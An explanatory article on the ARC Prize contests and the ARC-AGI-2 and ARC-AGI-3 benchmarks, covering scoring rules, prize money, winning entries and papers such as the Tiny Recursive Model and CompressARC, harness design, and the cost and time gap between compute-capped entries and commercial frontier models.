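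game score = min(1 + 2 + … + *k*, 1×*S₁* + 2×*S₂* + … + *n*×*Sₙ*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

where *S* is the level score, or zero for an unfinished level. The overall score is the average over all games. Here is an invented game with five levels, although real ones have at least six:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Program's moves | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.25 |
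| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 25 | 115% (capped) | 4.60 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 0.00 |

The weighted scores add up to 7.6 out of 15, so the program gets 50.7% for the game. Even with perfect play on the first four levels, it could have scored at most 10 out of 15, or 66.7%.

When the foundation tests commercial models, it saves money by stopping them once they use five times the baseline on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible because a level finished that slowly would earn less than 4%. But a model stopped on one level also can't attempt the later ones, which carry more weight.

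At the launch in March, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. These figures measure different things because, as with ARC-AGI-2, the human figure means only that at least two testers solved each game, however many moves they took. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

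### One GPU, nine hours and $850,000

Contest entries ran offline for up to nine hours on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, the same total as the four L4s in the ARC-AGI-2 track. A program that played the 55 games one at a time could spend an average of just under ten minutes on each. The human testers' median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

ARC Prize set aside $700,000 of the track's $850,000 as a Grand Prize for the first eligible program to score 100%. The five top-scoring programs shared $75,000, including $40,000 for first place. The remaining $75,000 went to two milestone awards, with deadlines on June 30 and September 30. Each award paid $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500 to the best three programs whose makers had published their code by the deadline, so other teams could build on it before the contest ended.

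The Grand Prize requires an average score of 100%, a far stricter condition than the 85% target for ARC-AGI-2. Because no game can score above 100%, a program must finish every level of every hidden game and match the human baseline overall in each one.

### The Duck

Tufa Labs had already won a small trial contest in the summer of 2025. Its program, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% on three hidden games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. A small neural network learned which moves were likely to change the picture, and the program tried those first. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, scored 6.71% by building a map of the positions it had reached. Both programs relied on organized trial and error, which uses many moves and is a drawback when every move is counted.

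The Duck, which won the first milestone award, gives the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6 a live Python session with the current grid stored in variables. The model writes and runs code, makes a move, looks at the result and continues. Once it has worked out which cells are walls, for example, it can write a few lines of code to find the shortest route.

The model can view the board as a picture or as a grid of text, and it can zoom in on a region. As the conversation grows, the software keeps the instructions but discards the oldest messages. This lets the model play indefinitely, but it may lose information it found early on.

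Second and third place went to Reki and to Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad. Both used Gemma-4-31B, another open-weight model, which chose its next moves directly from pictures of the board, without writing code. Reki's program also stopped clicking on any type of object that never responded. Murad had built extra software to propose several moves and choose among them, but the best run used none of it.

All of these programs still played very poorly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that The Duck scored 1.21% on the hidden games and Reki's program scored 0.87%.

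### From 1.21 percent to 72.56 percent

Harsidak Singh Banwait's entry, Sarbloh, reached 16.53%. Its first version had scored 0.27% at best. That version restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games and never finished one.

Banwait concluded that the model could plan well enough but could not see the board properly. As text, the grid is a string of 4,096 numbers, which makes it hard to tell which cells touch. On the first level of one public game, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after 200 to 300 moves when given the grid as text. It finished in 12 to 24 moves with a picture, and in 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could write code. The human baseline was about 10 moves.

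Sarbloh therefore analyzes each frame with ordinary code before the model receives it. The code lists the objects and labels anything it can calculate, such as which areas are connected, as fact. It can only guess what an object is for, so it labels this as a guess and suggests one move that would test it. On 23 games that Banwait had not used to build the software, the calculated facts were always right, but the guesses were right only 6% to 50% of the time.

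The evidence that perception is the main obstacle is weaker than Banwait suggests. The Gemini test was a single trial on an introductory level. In full runs on the public games, Sarbloh scored 59.4% without the written analysis and 63.5% with it, a small gain if perception is the main obstacle. The foundation concluded the opposite from its own tests, in which added software raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, though the foundation supplied the grids in the same way. That result doesn't settle the matter either, because the software let the model process the grids with code.

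Time also explains some of the difference between Sarbloh's public and hidden scores. The run without the analysis took 8.2 hours on the 25 public games, or about 20 minutes per game, and the contest has at least twice as many games.

Tufa Labs won the final ranking with 72.56%, sixty times The Duck's score, and Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model came second. The news report *ARC Prize 2026* doesn't describe this winner's method either. A better open-weight model probably doesn't fully explain the win, because Sarbloh finished 56 points behind using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the strongest of the three models that Thang and Phuong tested on ARC-AGI-2. Nobody reached 100%, so the $700,000 carries over to the next contest.

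### What should a model remember between moves?

Systems without a compute cap improved even faster. The first three rows of the table show their scores on the semi-private games, and the remaining rows show the scores in the December news report.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
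| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A harness is the software that sends a model the task, keeps its notes and collects its answers. The foundation's standard harness carries forward the model's replies but not its private reasoning. A provider adapter also preserves that reasoning, in a form outsiders can't read, and uses the model company's own software to condense long conversations.

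OpenAI argued for the second approach on July 29, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see no more than about 42 past grids.

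OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

*ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation chose a common setup to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who design software for these games. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested those harnesses on other games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation also wanted all models to play under the same conditions, and argued that a future AGI would not need outside help tailored to each new task.

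OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about the games, so the objection to tailored help doesn't apply to them. The argument about equal conditions is stronger, because an adapter score measures a model together with its maker's memory software, which differs between companies. By September the foundation was publishing both scores.

The gap between the standard harness and the adapter was widest at lower reasoning effort. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reports that at medium effort the model scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the adapter. The standard run also cost more at medium effort ($48,090) than at maximum effort ($26,098), because a model that plays badly needs more moves, and each move is another paid request. All these runs cost far more than the leaderboard's usual $10,000 limit, which ARC Prize evidently didn't apply here.

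OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. Constantin (2026) objected to the use of that number in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Constantin's headline goes too far, because the adapter gave Astra no hints and only let it keep its own work. The 99.9% is better evidence of whether Astra can learn the games, while the 62.7% shows how well it does when it has to write down everything it will need later.

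Harnesses built by other groups produced even larger gains on the public games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 85.1%. Such scores need caution because designers can study the public games. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a program that replays human moves and scores 100%.

### A complete record that the model can search

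The Duck discards old messages, and compaction replaces them with a summary that may leave out something important. *PRO-LONG* (Alexis Fox and colleagues, 2026), which won first place in the 2026 paper track, instead keeps a complete log of every board and move in a file. The model doesn't have to read the whole file because it can search it with text patterns or code it writes itself.

A log also lets the model test its ideas about a game. In one run, the model wrote a script that replayed every recorded move and checked whether its own coded version of the rules predicted the board that followed. In outline, such a check works like this:

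```
for step in log:
    if rule(step.before, step.move) != step.after:
        print("Rule fails at move", step.number)
```

Suppose that under the model's rule an arrow key moves a block one cell, but at move 37 the block slid all the way to a wall. The script finds the failure immediately, even hundreds of moves later. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a later study that uses the same system, points out that a rule kept as a written note can't be run this way.

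Adding the log raised a basic coding agent's score on the public games by an average of 18 percentage points across several commercial models. Fox and colleagues' system matched or beat the best existing harnesses with a quarter to a sixth of the tokens. It scored 97.4% with Claude Fable 5 and a limit of 2,000 moves, counting the better of two attempts. All of these results come from public games, so they don't establish how much the log would help on the hidden ones, but the method doesn't depend on any particular game.

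It also suits the scoring rule, which counts moves but not computation, so a program can run a script on the log without lowering its score. If the baseline for a level is 20 moves and the program has a 20-move solution, spending ten extra moves on an experiment cuts its score for that level from 100% to 44%.

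## What research did the paper awards reward?

ARC Prize gives separate prizes for papers because a team can raise its contest score with any method that works on the hidden puzzles, including months of tuning an existing system. In their 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the paper awards were for new concepts "regardless of how their solutions scored". The best paper that year earned $50,000, twice the prize for the best score.

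In the first two years, the main prizes went to work on these ideas:

| Prize | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Combining induction and transduction | Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that revises its answer |
| $20,000 | Test-time training | SOAR, a language model that learns from its own program searches |
| $5,000 | Searching a space of numerical "programs" | CompressARC, a network that looks for the shortest description of one puzzle |

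In both years, five runners-up received $2,500 each. The 2024 runners-up included the ARChitects and Barbadillo, who had written about their contest entries, and Jean-François Puget, who won the 2025 contest as one of NVARC's two members.

Researchers submitted 47 papers in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The news report *ARC Prize 2026* reports 708 for 2026. From 2025 to 2026, the number of papers grew nearly eightfold, while the number of teams grew about sixfold. More prize money probably helped, since ARC Prize raised the budget for papers to $450,000. It kept the three main prizes and added a $375,000 pool for other outstanding papers.

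First prize in 2026 went to Fox and colleagues for the searchable game log described above. The news report lists no other paper placings, though part of Chen's prize money came from the paper track. According to the report, nearly $1 million was paid out in 2026. The prizes in the two puzzle tracks total $850,000 and the three main paper prizes total $75,000, so most of the extra pool seems to have gone unspent.

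### How judges score a paper

The ARC Prize rules for 2026 tell judges to give each paper 0 to 5 points on six criteria, which count equally:

| Criterion | What the judges consider |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The score of the matching contest entry |
| Universality | Whether the method would work on other problems |
| Progress | How much the paper raises anyone's chance of reaching 85% |
| Theory | How well it explains why the method works |
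| Completeness | How fully it covers the entry |
| Novelty | How new the method is compared with published research |

Every paper needs a contest entry that demonstrates its method. The entry doesn't have to score well for the paper to be eligible, but a low score makes the extra pool hard to reach. Only papers rated above 4.5 qualify for that pool, which means more than 27 of the 30 points if the rating is an average. A paper with full marks on the other five criteria would still need more than 2 points for accuracy. ARC Prize doesn't explain how it converts a leaderboard score into points, and it keeps the marks private, so outsiders can't tell how much accuracy counted.

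### Writing the rule or drawing the answer

The winning paper of 2024, *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* by Wen-Ding Li and colleagues, compared the two basic ways to solve a puzzle. The team trained one model to write a program for the rule (induction) and another to predict the output grid directly (transduction). Both models had the same design and learned from the same puzzles but solved different ones. Writing programs worked better when a puzzle needed exact calculation or several steps, while direct prediction worked better when the rule depended on a visual impression that is hard to put into code.

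This difference makes it worthwhile to combine the solvers. If each solves 40% of the puzzles, the two together solve 40% when they solve the same ones, 64% when their successes are independent, and 80% when they never overlap. The contest allows two answers, so a program can submit one from each solver.

According to Chollet and colleagues, the best 2024 entries that used only one approach scored around 40%. One of these, by alijs, searched through combinations of ready-made grid operations without a language model. Akyürek and colleagues, who won second prize for test-time training, improved their score by combining approaches. Their model solved 53% of the public evaluation tasks by itself and 62.8% together with a program-writing model from Li's group.

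The organizers went further and concluded that only a combination of the two approaches could compete for the top score. This was already wrong in 2024, when the ARChitects won with 53.5% using a program that only predicted grids. The organizers mistakenly listed the team among those that combined both approaches.

### Programs as points in space

An ordinary program is hard to improve gradually because changing one symbol can break it. *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (Bonnet and Macfarlane, 2024) replaces the written program with a list of 256 numbers, *z*. One part of its 178-million-parameter network reads the example pairs and makes a first guess at *z*. The other part produces an output grid from *z* and an input grid.

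The first guess is often wrong, so the program improves it during the test. At each step it moves *z* in the direction that makes the known outputs more probable:

*z* ← *z* + α × ∇ [log P(*y₁* | *x₁*, *z*) + log P(*y₂* | *x₂*, *z*) + …]

Here *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the input and output of example *i*, ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase, and α is the step size. This method changes only the 256 numbers, while test-time training uses the same kind of step to change the network's weights.

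The search doubled the network's accuracy on puzzles unlike those in its training data, using up to 10,000 times as much computing as the first guess. Bonnet and Macfarlane found that their method beat test-time training on a small compute budget and lost to it on a much larger one. They suspect their network was trained on too few kinds of rule. If no point in the space represents the right rule, more searching can't find it, whereas test-time training can change what the network can represent.

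### Which part of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model did the work?

The first-place paper of 2025 grew out of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues had published earlier that year. HRM has only 27 million parameters and no language training, but it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. It has two small networks, and one updates its internal state more often than the other. Its designers compared this to fast and slow processing in the brain.

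HRM also goes over each puzzle up to 16 times, starting each pass from the state the previous one left. During training, the model receives a correction after every pass, which researchers call deep supervision.

The ARC Prize Foundation ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system at a time to see how much the score drops. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reports these results on ARC-AGI:

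| Part of HRM | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes with a correction after each | 19% | 39% |
| Two-speed recursion within each pass | 35.7% | 39.0% |

The repeated passes doubled the score, while the hierarchy that gave the model its name added about three points.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montréal, kept the repeated passes and simplified nearly everything else. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one network instead of two, with two layers instead of four. Each change roughly halves the number of parameters, reducing the total from 27 million to about 7 million. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, attribute the model's small size to the shared network, but having fewer layers also contributes.

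TRM works with three things: the puzzle *x*, its current answer *y*, and a set of numbers *z* that serves as working notes. In outline, it solves a puzzle like this:

```
repeat 16 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z = f(x, y, z)     # revise the notes
        y = f(y, z)            # revise the answer
```

The same network, *f*, does both jobs. It needs *y* as a record of its current answer and *z* as a record of how it reached that answer. Any cell of the answer can change in any round, as in the ARChitects' masked-diffusion model.

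In training, the model receives a correction at the end of each of the 16 rounds. The correction reduces

loss = −log P(correct grid | *y*) − log P(correct verdict | *y*)

The first term is small when *y* gives every cell the right color. The second trains the network to predict whether its answer is completely right. During training, a confident prediction that the answer is right ends work on that puzzle early, which saves time.

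With the settings above, which Jolicoeur-Martineau used for Sudoku, one round calls the network 21 times. Sixteen rounds of a two-layer network are therefore equivalent to one pass through 672 layers. Training a network that deep would normally take a lot of memory, because the software must store every layer's intermediate results to work out how each weight contributed to the error. TRM uses less memory because it traces the error back through only the last seven calls of each round.

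HRM looked back through even less, only the last two of its six calls, and this turned out to matter a lot. The following results are for Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles:

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Two networks instead of one | 82.4% |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| One state instead of separate *y* and *z* | 71.9% |
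| Looking back only as far as HRM does | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

When TRM learns only from the last calls, it loses nearly all its advantage over HRM. That may explain why the foundation found so little benefit from HRM's recursion, since training barely reached most of that recursion. However, the foundation tested HRM on ARC puzzles, while Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablation used Sudoku, where the rules are always the same and don't have to be inferred from examples.

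The improvement on ARC puzzles was much smaller. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with HRM's 40%. On ARC-AGI-2, TRM scored 8% and HRM scored 5%, a difference of fewer than four puzzles out of 120.

Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that TRM beat large language models such as DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with less than 0.01% of their parameters. That is remarkable for such a small network, but TRM can solve only the kind of puzzle it trained on, while those models can do many other things. Small networks can also need a lot of training. McGovern's training took 48 hours on four H100s.

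TRM trains on a whole collection of puzzles, so Chollet and colleagues are inaccurate when their 2025 report lists it among methods that build a network from scratch for one task, using only that task's examples. They presumably listed it there because it starts without any language training.

### Simpler versions of the same idea

Several groups have since asked how much of TRM's remaining structure is necessary. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged *y* and *z* into one state, *s*, which changes by the same rule at every step. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, the rule is

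*s* ← (1 − *a*) × *s* + *a* × *f*(*s* + *x*)

The rate *a* varies across the state. Where *a* is 1, the newest output replaces the old value. Where *a* is 1/13, each step moves the value a thirteenth of the way toward the new output, so 13 steps cover about 65% of the distance. The program reads its answer from the slow half of the state, so the fast half can act as working notes, much like *z*, without a separate rule.

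This version scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with TRM's published 44.6%, and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 7.8%. The ARC-AGI-2 difference is about half a puzzle, which is too small to be meaningful. The ARC-AGI-1 difference is about 22 of 400 puzzles, but some of it may come from better training settings, because Glass and colleagues used TRM's published ARC scores instead of retraining it with their own settings, as they did for Sudoku and mazes.

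They also list several studies that found HRM's hierarchy unnecessary. One of the simpler designs, the Universal Reasoning Model, runs a standard network in a loop and scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. It had twice as many layers as TRM and twice as much training. Matching TRM on ARC-AGI-1 may not require the loop either, since the small network by Vakde described earlier scored 44% by writing its answer one token at a time, like an ordinary language model.

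### One puzzle, no training data

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, does fit the organizers' description. For each puzzle, it starts with a randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters, about a ninetieth as many as TRM has. The network trains on that puzzle alone, fills in the missing output grid, and is not used again.

Liao and Gu follow the principle of minimum description length, a preference for short descriptions that AlexNot also uses to choose between programs. CompressARC applies it to a network's weights, so it can improve its description in small steps instead of trying one program after another.

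To measure length, the method uses the loss of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild data from a short code. With a penalty on the weights added, such a loss has the general form

loss = KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z*)) − log P(known grids | *z*, θ) + *R*(θ)

The first term is the length of the code *z* for this puzzle, measured by how far its distribution *q* departs from a fixed starting distribution *p*. The second is the length of the corrections needed to turn the network's predictions into the actual grids. The third, *R*, penalizes complicated weights θ.

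A small example shows why short descriptions favor real rules. If all ten colors are equally likely, specifying one cell takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so a 2-by-2 output from the toy puzzle takes about 13 bits. A network that has learned to fill the grid with the color of the one colored cell might give each correct cell a probability of 99%, which reduces the total for the four cells to 0.06 bits. Learning the rule also increases the first and third terms, so the rule has to be simple enough that these increases are smaller than the number of bits it saves.

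CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, 34% of the easier training tasks, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but it solved each puzzle without training on any others. Liao and Gu did help it by designing the network so that rotating or recoloring a puzzle rotates or recolors its answer in the same way. Other teams had to teach their models this through augmentation.

Each puzzle took about 20 minutes on an RTX 4070, a consumer GPU. At that speed, the 240 hidden tasks would take 80 GPU-hours, but a contest run provides 48. Several of these small networks could probably share one GPU, so the time limit is less of an obstacle than accuracy.

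### Programs that improve through trial and error

SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, belongs to the other tradition, in which a language model writes programs. It uses an evolutionary search in which the model writes many Python programs for each puzzle, the software runs them on the examples, and the model revises the most promising ones.

Such a search normally leaves the language model unchanged, so it starts each new puzzle with the same abilities. SOAR fine-tunes the model on its own searches and uses hindsight relabeling to learn from failed programs, as Barbadillo's 2025 system did. It trains the model both to write first attempts and to repair faulty ones, then searches again with the improved model.

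SOAR solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks using open-weight models. Chollet and colleagues describe this as an improvement "by up to 52%", but the wording on the ARC Prize results page suggests that 52% is the share of tasks solved. Earlier program searches often relied on people to write a special set of grid operations or a collection of solved puzzles, and SOAR needed neither.

Two of the 2025 runners-up, Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang, also used evolutionary search, but to improve the programs without changing the model. Berman's 2024 program had scored 53.6%, the highest on ARC-AGI-Pub, the leaderboard that allowed internet access and a much larger compute budget than Kaggle. His 2025 system writes its programs in plain English. For the toy puzzle, a first version might be "color the left column". Running this on an example leaves the right column empty, and the model might use that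 feedback to revise the program to "find the colored cell and fill the grid with its color". English can express rules that are awkward to code, but a language model has to carry out the instructions and may make mistakes.

Pang's system writes Python, which a computer follows exactly. It also builds a library of useful functions, so a function that finds the one colored cell in a grid could help with a later puzzle. Another runner-up, ArcMemo, likewise gives a language model a memory that carries over from one problem to the next.

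ARC Prize sees a common pattern in most of this work, which it calls the refinement loop. In this loop, a system repeatedly improves a program, an answer or a set of weights using a feedback signal. The kind of feedback varies widely. Berman's and Pang's systems can check every new program against the examples, while TRM, once trained, has no external feedback on whether a revision made its answer better or worse.

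### Did the awarded ideas reach the winning entries?

The ARChitects' 2024 system won only a runner-up prize as a paper, but it became the basis of NVARC's winning entry in 2025. The system had also won the 2024 contest, so other teams would surely have copied it without the paper award. Similarly, MindsAI had used test-time training in the contest since 2023, before Akyürek and colleagues wrote their prize-winning paper on it.

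The paper by Li and colleagues had its most direct influence through its data, ARC-Heavy, which the ARChitects used for their late 2024 run and the start of their 2025 work. The paper's main idea also reappeared in 2026, when Thang and Phuong had one model both draw a grid and write a program. On the games track, The Duck writes and runs Python as it plays. Both teams may have reached the idea independently of Li, because by then language models were good enough at programming to make it an obvious choice.

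Jolicoeur-Martineau published TRM in October 2025, and NVARC's winning entry included an improved version by the time the contest closed on November 3. But the scores discussed earlier suggest that TRM added little to NVARC's result. SOAR's approach has done worse in the contest so far, as Barbadillo's similar system solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

Latent program search and CompressARC have remained separate lines of research, and no winning entry through 2025 is known to have used either. Their role in 2026 is less certain because the press coverage doesn't explain the methods of the four teams that scored above 85%. The best sign that small networks may yet compete is the 76-million-parameter model that scored 35.69% on the 2026 leaderboard. Like TRM, it was trained from scratch, but it is about ten times as large and scored more than four times TRM's 8%.

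## How far behind uncapped frontier systems were the capped entries, and why?

When the 2024 contest closed in November, a bigger budget gave entrants almost no advantage. The ARChitects' capped program scored 53.5% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The best score on ARC-AGI-Pub, which had a $10,000 limit, was Jeremy Berman's 53.6% on the semi-private tasks.

Six weeks later, uncapped systems were far ahead. On December 20, ARC Prize announced results for a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The model made six attempts at each task on the cheaper setting and 1,024 on the more expensive one.

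| System | Date | Test set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects (capped) | November 2024 | Private | 53.5% | $0.10 |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | Semi-private | 75.7% | $20, later revised to $200 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | Semi-private | 87.5% | About $3,400, later revised to $20,000 |

The $3,400 is an inference from the first announcement, which gave $20 for the cheaper setting and said the more expensive one used 172 times as much compute. The revised figures come from the organizers' 2024 technical report. They must be rough, because they put the two settings a factor of 100 apart, not 172. By the revised figures, the cheaper setting beat the ARChitects by 22 points at 2,000 times the cost, and the more expensive one beat them by 34 points at 200,000 times the cost.

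### The gap on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025

When the 2025 contest closed on November 3, NVARC, which used a 4-billion-parameter model on four small GPUs, had scored 24.03% on the private tasks and 27.64% on the semi-private ones. GPT-5.1, a leading commercial model that OpenAI released later that month, scored 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2, according to a table by IntuitionLabs. That was about ten points below NVARC's semi-private score.

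The lead was brief. Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 before the end of November. By December 5, ARC Prize had measured Gemini 3 Pro at 31% for $0.81 per task and Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20.

The highest score that day, 54%, came from Poetiq, a startup that had built a refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro. The loop raised the cost to about $31 per task, 38 times the cost of the model alone. Over 120 tasks, the loop would solve about 28 more than the model alone and cost about $3,600 more, or $130 per extra task. Poetiq reported a similar score with Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task.

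Later in December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% for $15.72 per task. NVARC was then 30 points behind, or 27 using its semi-private score, but GPT-5.2 Pro cost about 79 times as much to run.

In both years, most of the gap appeared after the contest closed. Entrants could not improve their capped scores after the deadline, but companies kept releasing models, so a comparison made in December includes several weeks of progress that entrants could not match.

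### From 54 to 91 percent in 2026

An individual researcher set the next record. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that uses GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 to make up to 29 independent attempts at each task. Some attempts work from text, some from pictures of the grids, and some by writing code. If the early attempts agree, the system stops. Otherwise it puts all the reasoning into one long prompt and has three judge models read it. Each judge gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, and the system submits the two grids with the most points.

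The system uses judges because a hard puzzle often has a popular wrong answer. If 15 attempts agree on one wrong grid, 10 agree on another and 4 find the right one, a vote submits the two wrong grids. A judge that compares the arguments can still pick the right grid. On the public tasks, judging solved seven more test inputs than a majority vote would have, for 13% of the system's total cost.

Land also found that repeated refinement made results worse, because later attempts stayed too close to the first idea. This and Poetiq's seemingly contrary result can both be true, because refinement can improve on a single attempt and still be a worse use of money than many independent attempts.

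Land's system scored 72.9% on the semi-private tasks at $38.99 per task. Later in February 2026, an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's system for longer reasoning, scored 84.6% at about a third of the cost, $13.62 per task.

By July, a much cheaper method had reached a similar score, though only on public tasks. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (Zhu, 2026) divides the work among separate requests to a commercial model. The first request produces a description of how to read the grids, the second a rule, and the third a program. If the program fails on an example, another request revises the description and the rule, and the model writes a new program from them. The requests share the examples and the written rule, but not the earlier reasoning.

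This separation discourages patches that fit only the examples. In the toy puzzle from the first section, a model could patch a failing program by adding a line that returns four 4s whenever the input is example 2. This is harder when every correction has to go through a general rule. With GPT-5.5, the method raised the single-run score from 51.9% to 60.6%. A version that used both permitted answers reached 88% for about $4 per task. Zhu measured these results himself on puzzles anyone can study, so they are weaker evidence than the verified scores.

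The main ARC-AGI-2 results, in order, are:

| Date | System | Test set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC (capped) | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Semi-private | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Land | Semi-private | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Semi-private | 84.6% | $13.62 |
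| July 2026 | Zhu | Public | 88% | About $4 |
| November 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen (capped) | Private | 91.25% | At most $0.21 |

Chen's score is the highest in the table, but that doesn't mean capped entries had overtaken the best commercial models. The news report *ARC Prize 2026* describes the December results, in which Google's newest model was Gemini 4 Argon, a generation after Deep Think.

### How many months behind?

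Another measure of the gap is how long capped entries took to match a score that an uncapped system had already reached. Four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest, which closed on November 2, so capped entries had reached every score up to 85% by that date at the latest.

| Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Uncapped system | Capped entries, at the latest | Longest possible lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | December 5, 2025 | November 2, 2026 | 11 months |
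| 72.9% | February 3, 2026 | November 2, 2026 | 9 months |
| 84.6% | February 12, 2026 | November 2, 2026 | Just under 9 months |

The lags may be shorter, because teams could have passed these scores well before the deadline. But the uncapped results are dated by their announcements and papers, and a company has usually had its model for some time by then, which would lengthen the lags. Nine to eleven months is a reasonable estimate for entrants who had to wait for public tools and models.

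The capped entries' lag behind o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1 is unknown. The contest switched to ARC-AGI-2 three months after o3 was announced, so no later capped entry has an official score on the older private tasks.

### Newer models, more tokens, or different accounting?

Capped entries lag partly because most capped teams have to wait for strong open-weight models. Land's record shows how much a new model can matter, because a single newer system beat its elaborate software and two leading models within weeks.

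Public models were less than a year behind the best commercial ones. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports that Qwen3.8-27B, the open-weight model that Thang and Phuong used in 2026, scored 42.36% on the semi-private tasks at $0.45 per task when ARC Prize tested it without the contest's time limit. Opus 4.5, the best commercial model in early December 2025, had scored 37.6% at almost five times the cost.

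Uncapped systems also used far more tokens on each task, though with sharply diminishing returns. Going from 6 attempts to 1,024 raised o3's score by only 12 points. On one easy ARC-AGI-1 task, according to Chollet and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro found the answer with 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000. A capped contest run with Qwen3.8-27B allows an average of about 87,500 tokens per task, fewer than Deep Think used on that one.

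A higher token limit does not help every model. When Thang and Phuong raised the limit from 48,000 to 96,000 tokens on their 82 test inputs, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next went from 16 correct answers to 30, while Qwen3.8-27B stayed at 13.

Many attempts can also share a blind spot. Land describes a puzzle on which all 29 attempts failed. Colored cells sit inside shapes that look like spaceships, and the solver has to remove these cells and draw them as a line extending from the ship's nose.

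The effect of model size is harder to isolate because companies rarely publish the size of their commercial models. Results from the open models suggest that size alone doesn't determine the score. At the lower limit of 64,000 tokens, Flash-Next did no better than Qwen3.8-27B, despite having more than four times as many parameters. But NVARC's model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged only 33.06% on the semi-private tasks after a year of improvements and further training. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31% without any software built for the contest.

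The cost figures also measure different things. For a capped entry, the cost is the rental value of four GPUs. For a commercial model, it is normally the price charged to customers, which includes the company's other expenses and any profit. If GPT-5.2 Pro's price were five times the cost of its computing, the computing would still cost about $3 per task, or about 15 times as much as NVARC's entry. This difference could therefore make the gap look several times larger than it was, but only an enormous markup would explain all of it.

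The price of an unreleased model has to be guessed. ARC Prize's cost estimate for the cheaper o3 run rose tenfold, though the run itself hadn't changed, because the preview was not for sale and the organizers had to apply another model's price. In its leaderboard notes, ARC Prize bases one estimate on the price of o1-pro, an expensive OpenAI model, and some provisional figures on the price of Gemini 3 Pro. Costs can also vary between runs of the same system. Land's system cost $38.99 per task on the semi-private set and $19.69 on the public one, with similar scores.

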